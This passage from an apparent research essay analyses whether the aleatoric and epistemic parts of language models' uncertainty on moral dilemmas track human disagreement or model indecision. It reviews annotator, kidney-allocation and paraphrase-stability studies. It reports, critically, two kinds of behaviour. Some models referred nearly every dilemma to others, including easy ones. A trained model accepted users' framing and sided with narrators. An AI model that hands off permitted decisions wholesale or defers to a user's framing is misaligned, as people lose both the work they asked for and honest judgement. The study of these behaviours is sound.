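How to treat disagreement also depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Fleisig and colleagues draw on a distinction between descriptive labelling, which invites annotators to give their own opinions, and prescriptive labelling, which requires them to follow strict guidelines. A 70 to 30 split among annotators on a moral dilemma is part of the result in a descriptive task, but in a prescriptive task it suggests that the guidelines need improving, which might remove the split.

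Even a descriptive task has no fixed target until the researcher decides how to frame the question. In one experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite, annotators were less likely to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that it had the features the rule prohibits. They may have been thinking of the penalty for a violation.

This is a strong case for keeping individual labels, but it doesn't show that there is no moral truth. Mathematicians can reasonably disagree about an unproved conjecture that is either true or false. If annotators split 70 to 30, a moral realist could accept the perspectivist approach to data and still hold that the 30% are mistaken. The approach is also incomplete in practice, because most perspectivist papers still evaluate models against combined labels, according to a survey that Fleisig and colleagues cite. By that test, a model that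 reproduces the 70 to 30 split is less accurate than one that always gives the majority's answer.

### What a researcher has to declare

Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to state whether a task has a correct answer, whose perspectives determine it, and whether all perspectives count equally. Anyone who calls part of a model's moral uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic has to declare somewhat more:

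- whether the verdict predicts what people would say or judges what is right;
- for a prediction, which people it covers, how the question is worded, and what the model knows about each respondent;
- for a judgment, what would make a verdict correct (a moral truth, a named standard, an attitude or a procedure), and whether "no determinate answer" is allowed;
- what evidence could change the verdict, and whether other people's verdicts are part of it.

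A researcher may not be able to stay neutral by assuming a moral truth, because people's choices could still matter in other ways if there is none, such as for their own interests. Robinson gives this reason for rejecting an argument similar to the claim that nothing is at stake without a moral truth.

Spreading confidence over several views doesn't work either. In the assisted-suicide case, the 0.531 bits between the runs are entirely epistemic under realism, where there is one moral truth, and entirely due to an underspecified question under relativism, if the runs apply different standards. Giving the two views equal weight attributes about 0.27 bits to each source, which is wrong on both views.

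## Does the aleatoric part show how contested a question is?

Imagine two towns where half of all answers to "Is it wrong to read your partner's messages?" are "wrong". In the divided town, half the people always answer "wrong" and the other half always answer "not wrong". In the torn town, nobody has settled on an answer, and each person answers "wrong" half the time. The entropy identity distinguishes the two towns if the person is the varied factor.

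| | Total uncertainty | Within-person term | Between-person term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided town | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Torn town | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

Among people, the between-person term measures how contested a question is, and the within-person term measures how torn individuals are. Researchers usually call the model's counterpart of the between-person term epistemic, and they would call the within-person term aleatoric. Treating the aleatoric part as a measure of contestedness therefore confuses the two parts in the case of people.

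A survey that asks each person once finds 50% in both towns. Asking twice is enough to distinguish them, because people in the divided town always repeat their first answer, while people in the torn town change it half of the time. If variance is the measure of spread, two answers per person even give the exact split:

within-person share = P(two answers from one person differ) / P(answers from two random people differ)

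This is 0 in the divided town and 1 in the torn town.

### How often do people agree with themselves?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise the comparisons.

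In three of these comparisons, which the researchers had designed to be uncontroversial, over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the three controversial ones, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. The study also counts how many people fell into each band of stability, such as 80% to 90%, which is enough to put limits on both entropy terms. (The counts cover 55 people, three more than the reported sample.)

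| Share of answers for the more popular patient | Total uncertainty | Within-person term | Between-person term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.95 bits | 0.34–0.49 | 0.46–0.61 |
| 53% | 1.00 bits | 0.31–0.51 | 0.48–0.69 |
| 72% | 0.86 bits | 0.26–0.42 | 0.44–0.60 |

The within-person figures are probably slightly too low, because someone who is evenly torn will seldom split 20 answers evenly. Even so, real people fall between the two towns, with roughly half or more of the uncertainty between persons. The ensemble at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 represents them fairly well, and in a population like that, the dispute between people corresponds to the 0.531 bits between runs rather than the 0.469 bits within them.

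The averages hide large differences between individuals. On the comparison that split 63 to 37, 20 people never changed their answer, while four split their answers almost evenly. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when the weights they gave to the patients' features produced similar scores for the two patients.

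In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) had people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing a few people to save others, then rate them again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of people crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.66. If nobody's underlying view changed in between, this correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between people, so about two thirds of the variance was lasting disagreement and one third was variation within individuals.

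However, people's views may change, and then the within-person term measures more than indecision. Someone who firmly favours one patient on Monday and the other on Friday has the same average as someone who is torn on both days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed 404 people through three to five sessions of kidney choices in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) and found that they changed 6% to 20% of their repeated answers, depending on the comparison. Some participants relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what they thought or become tired, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it.

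Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated comparison twice per session, so their design would allow a finer split. The chain rule could divide the total into lasting differences between people, changes in one person from session to session, and wavering within a session, which is the only one of the three that is clearly indecision.

In a second analysis by Boerstler and colleagues, people look almost as inconsistent with themselves as with others, partly because of the method. The researchers fitted statistical models to people's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of two single sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed on 73.4%. A single session has only 60 answers, so its model is imprecise. Even when the researchers simulated people who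 always followed one fixed rule, models of two sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The models of different people contained less of this error because they used more answers, so the true gap is probably wider than six points.

In both kidney studies, people disagreed more with one another on the comparisons where their own answers were less consistent. Some of this is arithmetic, since nobody can waver much on a question that gets the same answer 99% of the time. Any measure that tracks one kind of variation across questions like these will tend to track the other too, so a correlation with human disagreement doesn't show which kind it reflects.

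### What changes when a model predicts the answers

Disagreement among people can still appear in the aleatoric part of a language model's uncertainty if the model predicts what people would say. If several well-trained models learn to predict answers in the divided town without knowing who is answering, they all give "wrong" a probability of 50%. The within-run term is then 1 bit and the between-run term is 0, because the runs now vary the model's weights instead of the person answering.

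The aleatoric part reflects the dispute, but models trained on the town where each person is torn would also predict 50% and get the same aleatoric and epistemic figures. At best, the aleatoric part measures the entropy of everyone's pooled answers, which combines disagreement between people with each person's own indecision.

The aleatoric part can reflect how divided people are only if the model's verdict is a forecast of their answers, which it may no longer be after post-training. We therefore have to test whether an actual model's aleatoric part follows human division.

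### Dilemmas with many human verdicts

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* makes the most direct comparison for moral questions. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters gave 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. To make models less likely to recall the original threads, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from the forum.

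Ten models judged the dilemmas at a temperature of 1. Their share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The shares matched well where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters were almost evenly divided, the average difference for the GPT models rose to about 0.34, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

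A model that always gave the majority's verdict would produce the same pattern, with a difference of at most 0.1 where 90% of people agree and of 0.5 where they split evenly. The models did somewhat better, but their verdicts were still much less spread out than people's. If the human split is exactly even, a difference of 0.34 means that a model divides its verdicts 84 to 16, so the average entropy of the models' verdicts on such dilemmas is at most 0.63 bits, compared with 1 bit for people. Since the aleatoric part can't be larger than the total entropy, it too must understate how divided the commenters were.

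An estimate that is always too low could still rank dilemmas correctly by how disputed they are. But the differences between shares don't show whether a model's verdicts become more spread out as human agreement falls.

Two other results suggest that variation between runs comes closer to the human pattern. When the researchers pooled verdicts from several models, the average difference fell to 0.22, lower than for any model alone. On the most divided dilemmas it was about 0.30. Pooling adds the disagreement between models to the uncertainty within each of them, so the pooled verdicts can be more spread out than the average model's. In another method, the researchers gave each prompt a different set of moral values, drawn from those that commenters had mentioned in similar dilemmas. They report that this improved the match by 64.3%. If the set of values is the factor being varied, any extra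 spread from changing the set belongs to the between-run term.

By default, the models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs.

### Where frontier models disagree

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five frontier models from early 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and three times with reasoning on.

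Without reasoning, all five models reached the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed, so about fifteen scenarios split four to one and six split three to two. If each model gave its verdict with probability 1, the between-model term for these 21 scenarios would average 0.79 bits and the within-model term would be zero.

Each model's verdicts were quite firm. In either mode, its three answers differed from one another on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios, and it gave the same verdict to both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. Models from different companies, however, often gave different verdicts.

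Madur observes that most of the 21 disputed scenarios are cases that moral philosophers already treat as contested. If so, models disagree with each other on contested questions, as people do, and this disagreement adds to the term usually called epistemic. A researcher who used only one of these models and varied the wording would find little uncertainty of either kind on most of the contested cases.

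This evidence has gaps. Madur wrote the scenarios and collected no human verdicts on them, so "contested" is one person's description. Three of the models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the within-run term. Three answers are also too few to detect mild uncertainty, because a model that favours one verdict 90% of the time will give three identical answers in 73% of cases. Models from different companies may disagree because the companies trained them to different standards, whether or not the public is divided.

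Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together on the disputed scenarios, where the number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. If that effect is real, the between-model term can shrink while people remain just as divided. But Madur chose these scenarios because the models disagreed about them without reasoning, so agreement would still tend to rise if reasoning only changed a few verdicts at random. Across all 100 scenarios, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. Madur also notes that the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

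The amount of reasoning differed greatly between different companies' models. Claude used an average of 33 tokens per answer and changed its verdict on 1% of scenarios, while Qwen used 2,639 tokens and changed its verdict on 9%.

### Asking how people would divide

A model may be able to predict that people disagree even when its own verdict hardly varies. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on posts labelled for hate speech or emotion and on chatbot replies compared for helpfulness. To get a predicted split, they either asked the model what proportion of annotators would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers.

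The stated proportion followed the variance in the annotators' labels more closely than sampling did in 95% of 120 comparisons, and on the most divided items it came closer to the true split in 98%. The wording of the sampling prompt probably explains much of this. A model that predicts a 60 to 40 split among annotators should still name the majority's label all ten times, which would make its answers look certain. Similarly, a model may give ten identical answers to "Is this wrong?" because it has a firm verdict, even if it could accurately estimate that 40% of people would disagree.

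Chat models trained on human preferences usually predicted the split better when they first reasoned step by step. But on the most divided items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat the corresponding chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer makes these models better suited to predicting the majority's label than the size of the minority.

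### Checking the aleatoric part against annotators

The studies so far compare a model's verdicts or stated proportions with how people's answers split. For labelling tasks where several people judge the same item, researchers have also tested the aleatoric estimate itself.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used Reddit comments, each labelled with emotions by three to five people. They trained only the final layer of an older language model, drew 30 plausible versions of that layer, and applied the entropy identity, varying the version. They averaged the aleatoric part for each of 23 emotions and compared it with how often annotators disagreed about that emotion. The rank correlation was 0.489 when the training labels preserved the annotators' split and 0.556 when they recorded only the majority's choice.

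The version trained on majority labels did at least as well, which is encouraging because those labels don't show how raters split. But with only 23 emotions the estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.10 to 0.78 and 0.14 to 0.84. On a second set of comments the correlations fell to 0.336 and 0.417. An ordinary ensemble of five separately trained layers reached only 0.29 and 0.36 on the first set.

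The comparison is also between emotions, not comments. The correlation could arise because some emotions are vaguer than others, even if the estimate were no higher for disputed comments than for clear ones. Similarly, an estimate of moral uncertainty could be higher for questions about euthanasia than for questions about theft, but no higher for the euthanasia cases people disagree about than for those they agree on.

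Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) report a much higher correlation, 0.785, in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. They used restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, ambiance and noise. Their epistemic estimate is the variance among five small predictors. Their aleatoric estimate is a separate output trained to predict how annotators had labelled similar reviews, not the within-run term of an ensemble. Without that output, the correlation fell to 0.356. The best replacement that used no annotator labels reached 0.523.

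The 0.785 is a correlation with how often annotators marked an aspect as "unknown", which also differs from moral disagreement. If a review never mentions noise, every annotator may choose "unknown", and the item counts as highly ambiguous although the annotators agree. Such an item is more like a dilemma that doesn't say whether the partner consented than one that divides people who know all the facts. With the same method, the correlation was at most 0.463 on hate speech and 0.198 on emotions.

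Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, also tested models without disagreement labels, training eight image classifiers on photographs of objects or faces with one label per picture. Each model's uncertainty had a rank correlation of between 0.24 and 0.55 with human disagreement, and disagreement between the models was only modestly better correlated with human disagreement. All eight models agreed on 50.4% of the object photographs and 33.5% of the faces on which the annotators disagreed. The 50.4% figure exaggerates the problem, because about 50 people labelled each object and one person's mistake was enough to count them as divided.

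| Task | Did training use annotators' splits? | Rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Yes | 0.785 |
| The same reviews | No | 0.36–0.52 |
| Hate speech (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Yes | up to 0.46 |
| Emotions, by comment (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Yes | up to 0.20 |
| Emotions, by category (Inoshita and Ueno) | Yes | 0.49, then 0.34 on new comments |
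| Emotions, by category (Inoshita and Ueno) | No | 0.56, then 0.42 on new comments |
| Photographs (Singh and Pakrashi) | No | 0.24–0.55 |

The last row uses each model's total uncertainty, not an aleatoric part. The figures can't be ranked against one another because they come from different tasks, but they do show that training on splits doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

### What carries over to moral questions?

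Without disagreement labels, the correlations in these tests range from about 0.25 to 0.55. Even a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in human rankings. An estimate this imprecise might help a developer find a batch of dilemmas that are more disputed than average, but it would be a poor guide to whether people disagree about any particular dilemma.

The aleatoric part may be a weaker sign of how contested a question is when the moral verdicts come from a chatbot. The classifiers in these tests learned directly from human labels for the task, which a chatbot usually has not done, and Kwon and colleagues found that a model's confidence varied little between features of the driverless-car dilemmas. The best evidence from moral questions that the aleatoric part does reflect contestedness is still Scherrer and colleagues' 2023 survey, which found higher within-form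 entropy on ambiguous dilemmas.

Developers could instead train a model's uncertainty to follow human disagreement. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, did this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. Their model gives a label and a confidence score, and its reward is higher the closer that score is to the share of annotators who chose the label. They report a closer match to human disagreement without worse task performance. The forum verdicts in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* could supply similar training data for moral questions. A model trained on them would predict how that forum's commenters divide, and a developer could use the prediction without splitting the model's uncertainty.

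Such a forecast would still give the divided town and the torn town the same score, because each commenter's verdict counts once. To find out which kind of division a model's aleatoric part follows, researchers would need questions on which the pooled answers split the same way for different reasons. One might be a familiar dispute on which most people have a firm view, and another an unfamiliar choice between kidney patients on which many people waver. Asking the same people repeatedly would show whether they hold firm or waver. A model that only forecasts the next answer should have the same aleatoric part for both questions. If that part were consistently larger for the familiar dispute, it would depend on how contested the question is and not just on the pooled split.

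## Does the epistemic part show the model's own indecision?

Half of a model's answers to the assisted-suicide question may be "permissible" for three different reasons. The model may have no stable leaning, so that its answers drift from run to run. It may judge the options evenly balanced, and pick at random when the prompt forces a choice. Or it may give a firm verdict that reverses when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the order of the options. With wording as the varied factor, the split might look like this:

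| State of the model | Probability of "permissible" in four wordings | Within-run term | Between-run term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable leaning | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.846 bits | 0.154 bits |
| Judges the options balanced | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm verdict that flips | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The between-run term does not measure indecision. Of the three models, the flipping one has the highest term, although it answers every wording with certainty. The model with no stable leaning, which best fits the word "undecided", scores only 0.154 bits. A model without a view might also give 0.5 under every wording. Its between-run term would then be zero, and the split would not distinguish it from the balanced model.

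These scores also depend on the prompt. If the prompt offered "evenly balanced" as a third answer, the balanced model would always choose it and score zero on both terms. If the flipping model changes its answer only when the options are reordered, and the researcher never reorders them, it also scores zero on both.

### Small changes that reverse a verdict

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how often edits to 2,939 Reddit dilemmas changed a model's verdict on who was at fault. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which came out between autumn 2024 and spring 2025 and are now several generations old. Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, while shifting the point of view changed 24.3%.

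Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface flips as noise, because three runs on the unedited text failed to agree in 8.3% of cases on average. That baseline is too high. They compared a single run on the edited text with the most common verdict of the three, and if the runs on a case vary between only two verdicts, chance alone would make the single run differ only about 3% to 6% of the time. Changing the point of view has a much larger effect than chance would, but point of view may not be wholly irrelevant to the verdict, since the researchers acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change who seems responsible or what they seem to have intended.

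A flip rate alone can't show whether a model is undecided. If a model is evenly split on both versions of a dilemma, its answers will differ half the time. The flip rate will be the same if the model is firm on every version but rewording the dilemma reverses its verdict in half of all cases. Running the same wording several times can distinguish the two. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of dilemmas, yet changing the point of view flipped 17.2% of its verdicts, so many of those flips were probably from one firm verdict to another.

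A model's entropy on the original text also predicted the dilemmas on which its verdict would flip. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 when the researchers used separate runs for the two measurements. Some of this correlation would appear even if the edits had no effect, since a model that splits 70 to 30 on every version will change its answer 42% of the time. But it also fits the idea that edits change a verdict more easily when it is near a tie. If so, the within-run and between-run terms partly reflect the same closeness to a tie, and neither isolates indecision.

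Edits changed the verdict "no one at fault", the closest to a judgment of balance, in 54.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% for "the other party is at fault". In one dilemma, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

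Changing the instructions had a similar effect to changing the story. The researchers asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for it afterwards, or moved the instructions to the system message, where developers normally put them. Any two of these formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit of 14 dilemmas, also has models decide before writing any reasoning. A flip in that audit is therefore a change in the model's immediate answer, which might be different after deliberation.

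In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) found large swings between paraphrases in newer models too. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three dilemmas in which the model acts as an agent for a business. In one, a financial company's agent has to decide whether to answer a customer's question about data policy or send a link, which is what the company prefers. Each dilemma had five paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes, with 100 runs of each combination. At a single level of stakes, the rate at which a model took a given action differed by up to 99 percentage points between paraphrases. For eight of the nine models, the difference exceeded 50 points in at least one dilemma.

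They also score decisiveness, as

D = 1 − 4 × average of p̄(1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the rate of taking the action at one level of stakes, averaged over the paraphrases. They interpret a low score as a sign that the model is close to tossing a coin. But a model that always acts under two paraphrases and never under the other three has p̄ = 0.4 and a decisiveness of 0.04, although each of its answers is certain. Their separate stability score, based on the variance between paraphrases, identifies the difference. It is close to 0 for this model and close to 1 for a model that tosses a coin under every paraphrase.

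Irrelevant context can move a verdict without reversing it. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional texts, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral scenarios. They tested GPT-4.1 and three models with 3 or 4 billion weights. On ambiguous dilemmas, the texts shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Even in clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 points less likely to choose the action that follows the moral rule. GPT-4.1 was less affected than the small models, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect.

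Shifts of this size add little to the between-run term. If a distractor moves a probability from 50% to 70%, the term is 0.03 bits, and nearly all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

### Flips that come from the answer format

Some models answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of an act and when asked whether they oppose it. Huang, in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the causes in ten models from 2025 and 2026, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The cause might be a bias toward the word "no", toward the position where it appears, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes.

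Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest difference between the two questions, 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for the other 0.21. Asking both questions does not reveal every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no difference between the two questions, but when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B, it strongly preferred whichever one affirmed the question.

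Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 equivalent forms. These ratings give a stance, θ, from −1 to 1, where 0 means the model rates both courses equally. The stance typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stances were close to the average of all the models, even though its yes-or-no answers depended heavily on the question.

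Two further numbers link the stance to the yes-or-no answer. One is m, how far a change of wording pushes the model along the stance scale. The other is s, how wide a range of stances produces mixed answers, so that a small s means a decisive model. The probability of endorsing an act under two opposite wordings is then

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)]

Suppose two models both rate the options equally (θ = 0) and wording pushes both by the same amount (m = 0.4).

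| | Probabilities under the two wordings | Within-run term | Between-run term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive model (s = 0.1) | 0.982 and 0.018 | 0.130 bits | 0.870 bits |
| Hesitant model (s = 0.8) | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.956 bits | 0.044 bits |

The decisive model's epistemic part is about 20 times larger, even though changes in wording shift both models by the same amount. Real models differ at least this much, since Huang's estimates of s range from 0.03 to 0.95, all from runs at a temperature of 1. Post-training that makes a model more decisive could therefore raise its epistemic part without making it less sure of its stance.

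### Offering a way not to choose

Dickerson and colleagues put their kidney choices to both models and people, with and without the option of flipping a coin. The models, from 2024 and 2025, include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

With a forced choice, 17.3% of people's answers went to the patient the majority did not choose, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the models. This gap doesn't measure indecision, because the human figure also includes disagreement between people, while each model's figure comes from 60 repetitions by the same model. A fairer comparison would use repeated answers from one person, which Boerstler and colleagues collected for other pairs of patients.

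The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. People did so significantly more often, and their indecision was spread fairly evenly across the comparisons. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku expressed indecision most often, but still much less often than people.

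Yet some of these firm choices reversed when Dickerson and colleagues removed the earlier questions and answers from the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to the other patient in 36% of the comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched. Nearly all the reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependents. A coin flip would have represented some models better on these comparisons, because their firm answers depended on the prompt.

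Models that avoid coin flips may still avoid choosing in other ways. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models could refer Moral Machine dilemmas to someone else, and did so in 68% to 100% of cases. Llama-3.3-70B, which rarely flipped a coin over kidneys, referred at least 97.7%. The study interprets the high rates as appropriate uncertainty about dilemmas with no objectively correct answer. But some Moral Machine scenarios, such as those that set people against pets, divide the public much less than others, and a model that refers nearly every case can't be distinguishing hard dilemmas from easy ones. It may instead have learned to hand over life-and-death decisions.

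Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach indecision. They fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who could choose a patient or flip a coin. None flipped a coin before training, and all did so fairly often afterwards. But over 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models did not flip one in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

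Some of these errors were unavoidable. If people flipped a coin in a quarter of cases, with no pattern, even a model that matched this rate exactly would miss 75% of their coin flips. Fine-tuning also teaches the model to predict what people would do. When it chooses a coin flip, it is predicting that people would be undecided, and it might be confident in that prediction.

### Decisive but easy to sway

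Training can make verdicts more consistent without making them better justified. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemma-4 4B, a small 2026 model, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
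|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that was indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Conflicts in which it sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals chosen for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story in almost half of the conflicts, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often than before. A researcher who varied only the order of the options would not detect this. They would probably find a smaller epistemic part and might conclude that training had resolved the model's indecision. The first row comes from the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas.

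Four well-chosen examples in the prompt had a stronger effect than training, reducing order flips to 2.1% but raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will rely on the premise that is easiest to find, which is the one in the prompt. They trained only one size of model, and the model itself scored the hedging and framing, although scoring by a larger model confirmed the direction of both changes.

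### Is instability the same as having no settled view?

A defender of the epistemic reading could reply that giving unstable answers is the same as lacking a settled view. If someone firmly answered "permissible" in the morning and "impermissible" in the evening, we would not say they had made up their mind. A language model may have no feeling of doubt to report, so its pattern of answers may be the only evidence of whether it has a settled view.

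Some evidence suggests that the epistemic part does show the model's own indecision. Huang found that the format changed answers most on dilemmas where the model rated the two courses about equally. *Consistency Is Not Validity* found a similar pattern when models judged which of two human-written arguments was better. A 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed its choice with the order of the arguments in 16.6% of the pairs that people rated about equal, but in only 2.6% of those where people had the clearest preference. It declared a tie in just 0.4% of all pairs, and its choice mostly changed with the order in cases where a person might have said "I can't decide".

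But the 4-billion-weight version also changed its choice in 22.7% of the pairs with the clearest human preference, where there is little to be undecided about. And a model whose yes-or-no answers flip may have a stable view that appears in other formats. When Huang let models state their decision in their own words, 97.5% of replies committed to one course of action, and these decisions agreed closely with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). In such cases the flips show that the yes-or-no format measures the model's view badly.

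Libert and colleagues consider their data compatible both with a model having an underlying policy that surface wording obscures and with its having no policy beyond its dependence on wording. The defender's reply is most convincing when a model's ratings, free-text decisions and forced choices all change with irrelevant details. Even then, the between-run term would detect only one form of indecision, because it would be zero for a model that has no view and gives 0.5 under every wording.

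### Evidence that would support a claim of indecision

Several tests together could distinguish the three states. The table shows what one would expect from each.

| Test | No stable leaning | Judges the options balanced | Firm verdict that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one wording many times | Mixed answers | Mixed answers | The same answer |
| Change irrelevant details | The mix drifts | The mix stays near half and half | The answer reverses |
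| Offer "undecided" and "evenly balanced" | Often "undecided" | "Evenly balanced" | Usually neither |
| Give a new, relevant argument for one side | Moves towards that side | Moves towards that side | May not move |
| Repeat an argument already in the prompt | May move | Stays put | May not move |

Repeated runs are the easiest test to add. Libert and colleagues ran each paraphrase 100 times, which is enough to distinguish a firm reversal from an even mix of answers. Researchers should also ask the model for ratings and for decisions in its own words, to check whether the instability comes from the answer format.

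An option to abstain is harder to interpret. *Second Guess* (2026) adds "I don't know" to factual multiple-choice questions and counts any change of answer as an abstention, even if the model switches to another definite answer. This could help catch unreliable answers, but for moral questions it would by definition count a switch from one definite answer to another as indecision. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models often filled gaps in a question with unstated assumptions, for example by completing a partial ranking alphabetically. Offering an explicit uncertainty option stopped this in some settings but not others, so a model that doesn't use the option may have failed to detect that the question was open.

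It would help to know whether a model abstains because of its own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests this by asking 1,000 questions twice, the second time with an option to abstain. It then models the probability of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function and confidence comes from the first round. An extended version adds measures of the question's content, to check whether the model merely abstains on certain topics. Difficulty is the average accuracy on the question, which a moral dilemma lacks, but a researcher could use the degree of human disagreement instead. If low confidence still predicted abstention, that would be better evidence of indecision than a high rate of abstention on every question about death.

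A model's explanations may also show indecision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) searches people's reasoning about kidney patients for signs of indecision, including hedging, back-and-forth reasoning, self-correction and open statements of difficulty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for a related sign, the rechecking of a conclusion, in three reasoning models from 2025. On dilemmas where a model rechecked its conclusion in every prompt format, verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on dilemmas where it never rechecked. But rechecking can also be a stylistic habit. QwQ-32B did it often and was the least stable of the models, and its "but wait" remarks seldom led to a consistent conclusion.

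Testing resistance to argument requires arguments for both sides and at least one irrelevant argument. If the model is undecided, a good argument for either side should move it more than an irrelevant one. If every argument moves it equally, it is easy to sway, which is different from being undecided. The prompt should not attribute the arguments to the user, because the model may defer to the user, just as it may defer to earlier answers in self-conditioning.

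Adding a decisive consideration gives a clearer result. Libert and colleagues made versions of their dilemmas in which everyone affected preferred the same option and the relevant authority permitted it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.4 chose that option essentially every time, although its verdicts were unstable on the open version, which lacked these facts. One would expect this from a model that was undecided only while the question was open. In the data-policy dilemma, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and GLM 5.1 were inconsistent on the open version and often chose wrongly even on the resolved one, so the dilemma's difficulty alone can't explain their inconsistency.
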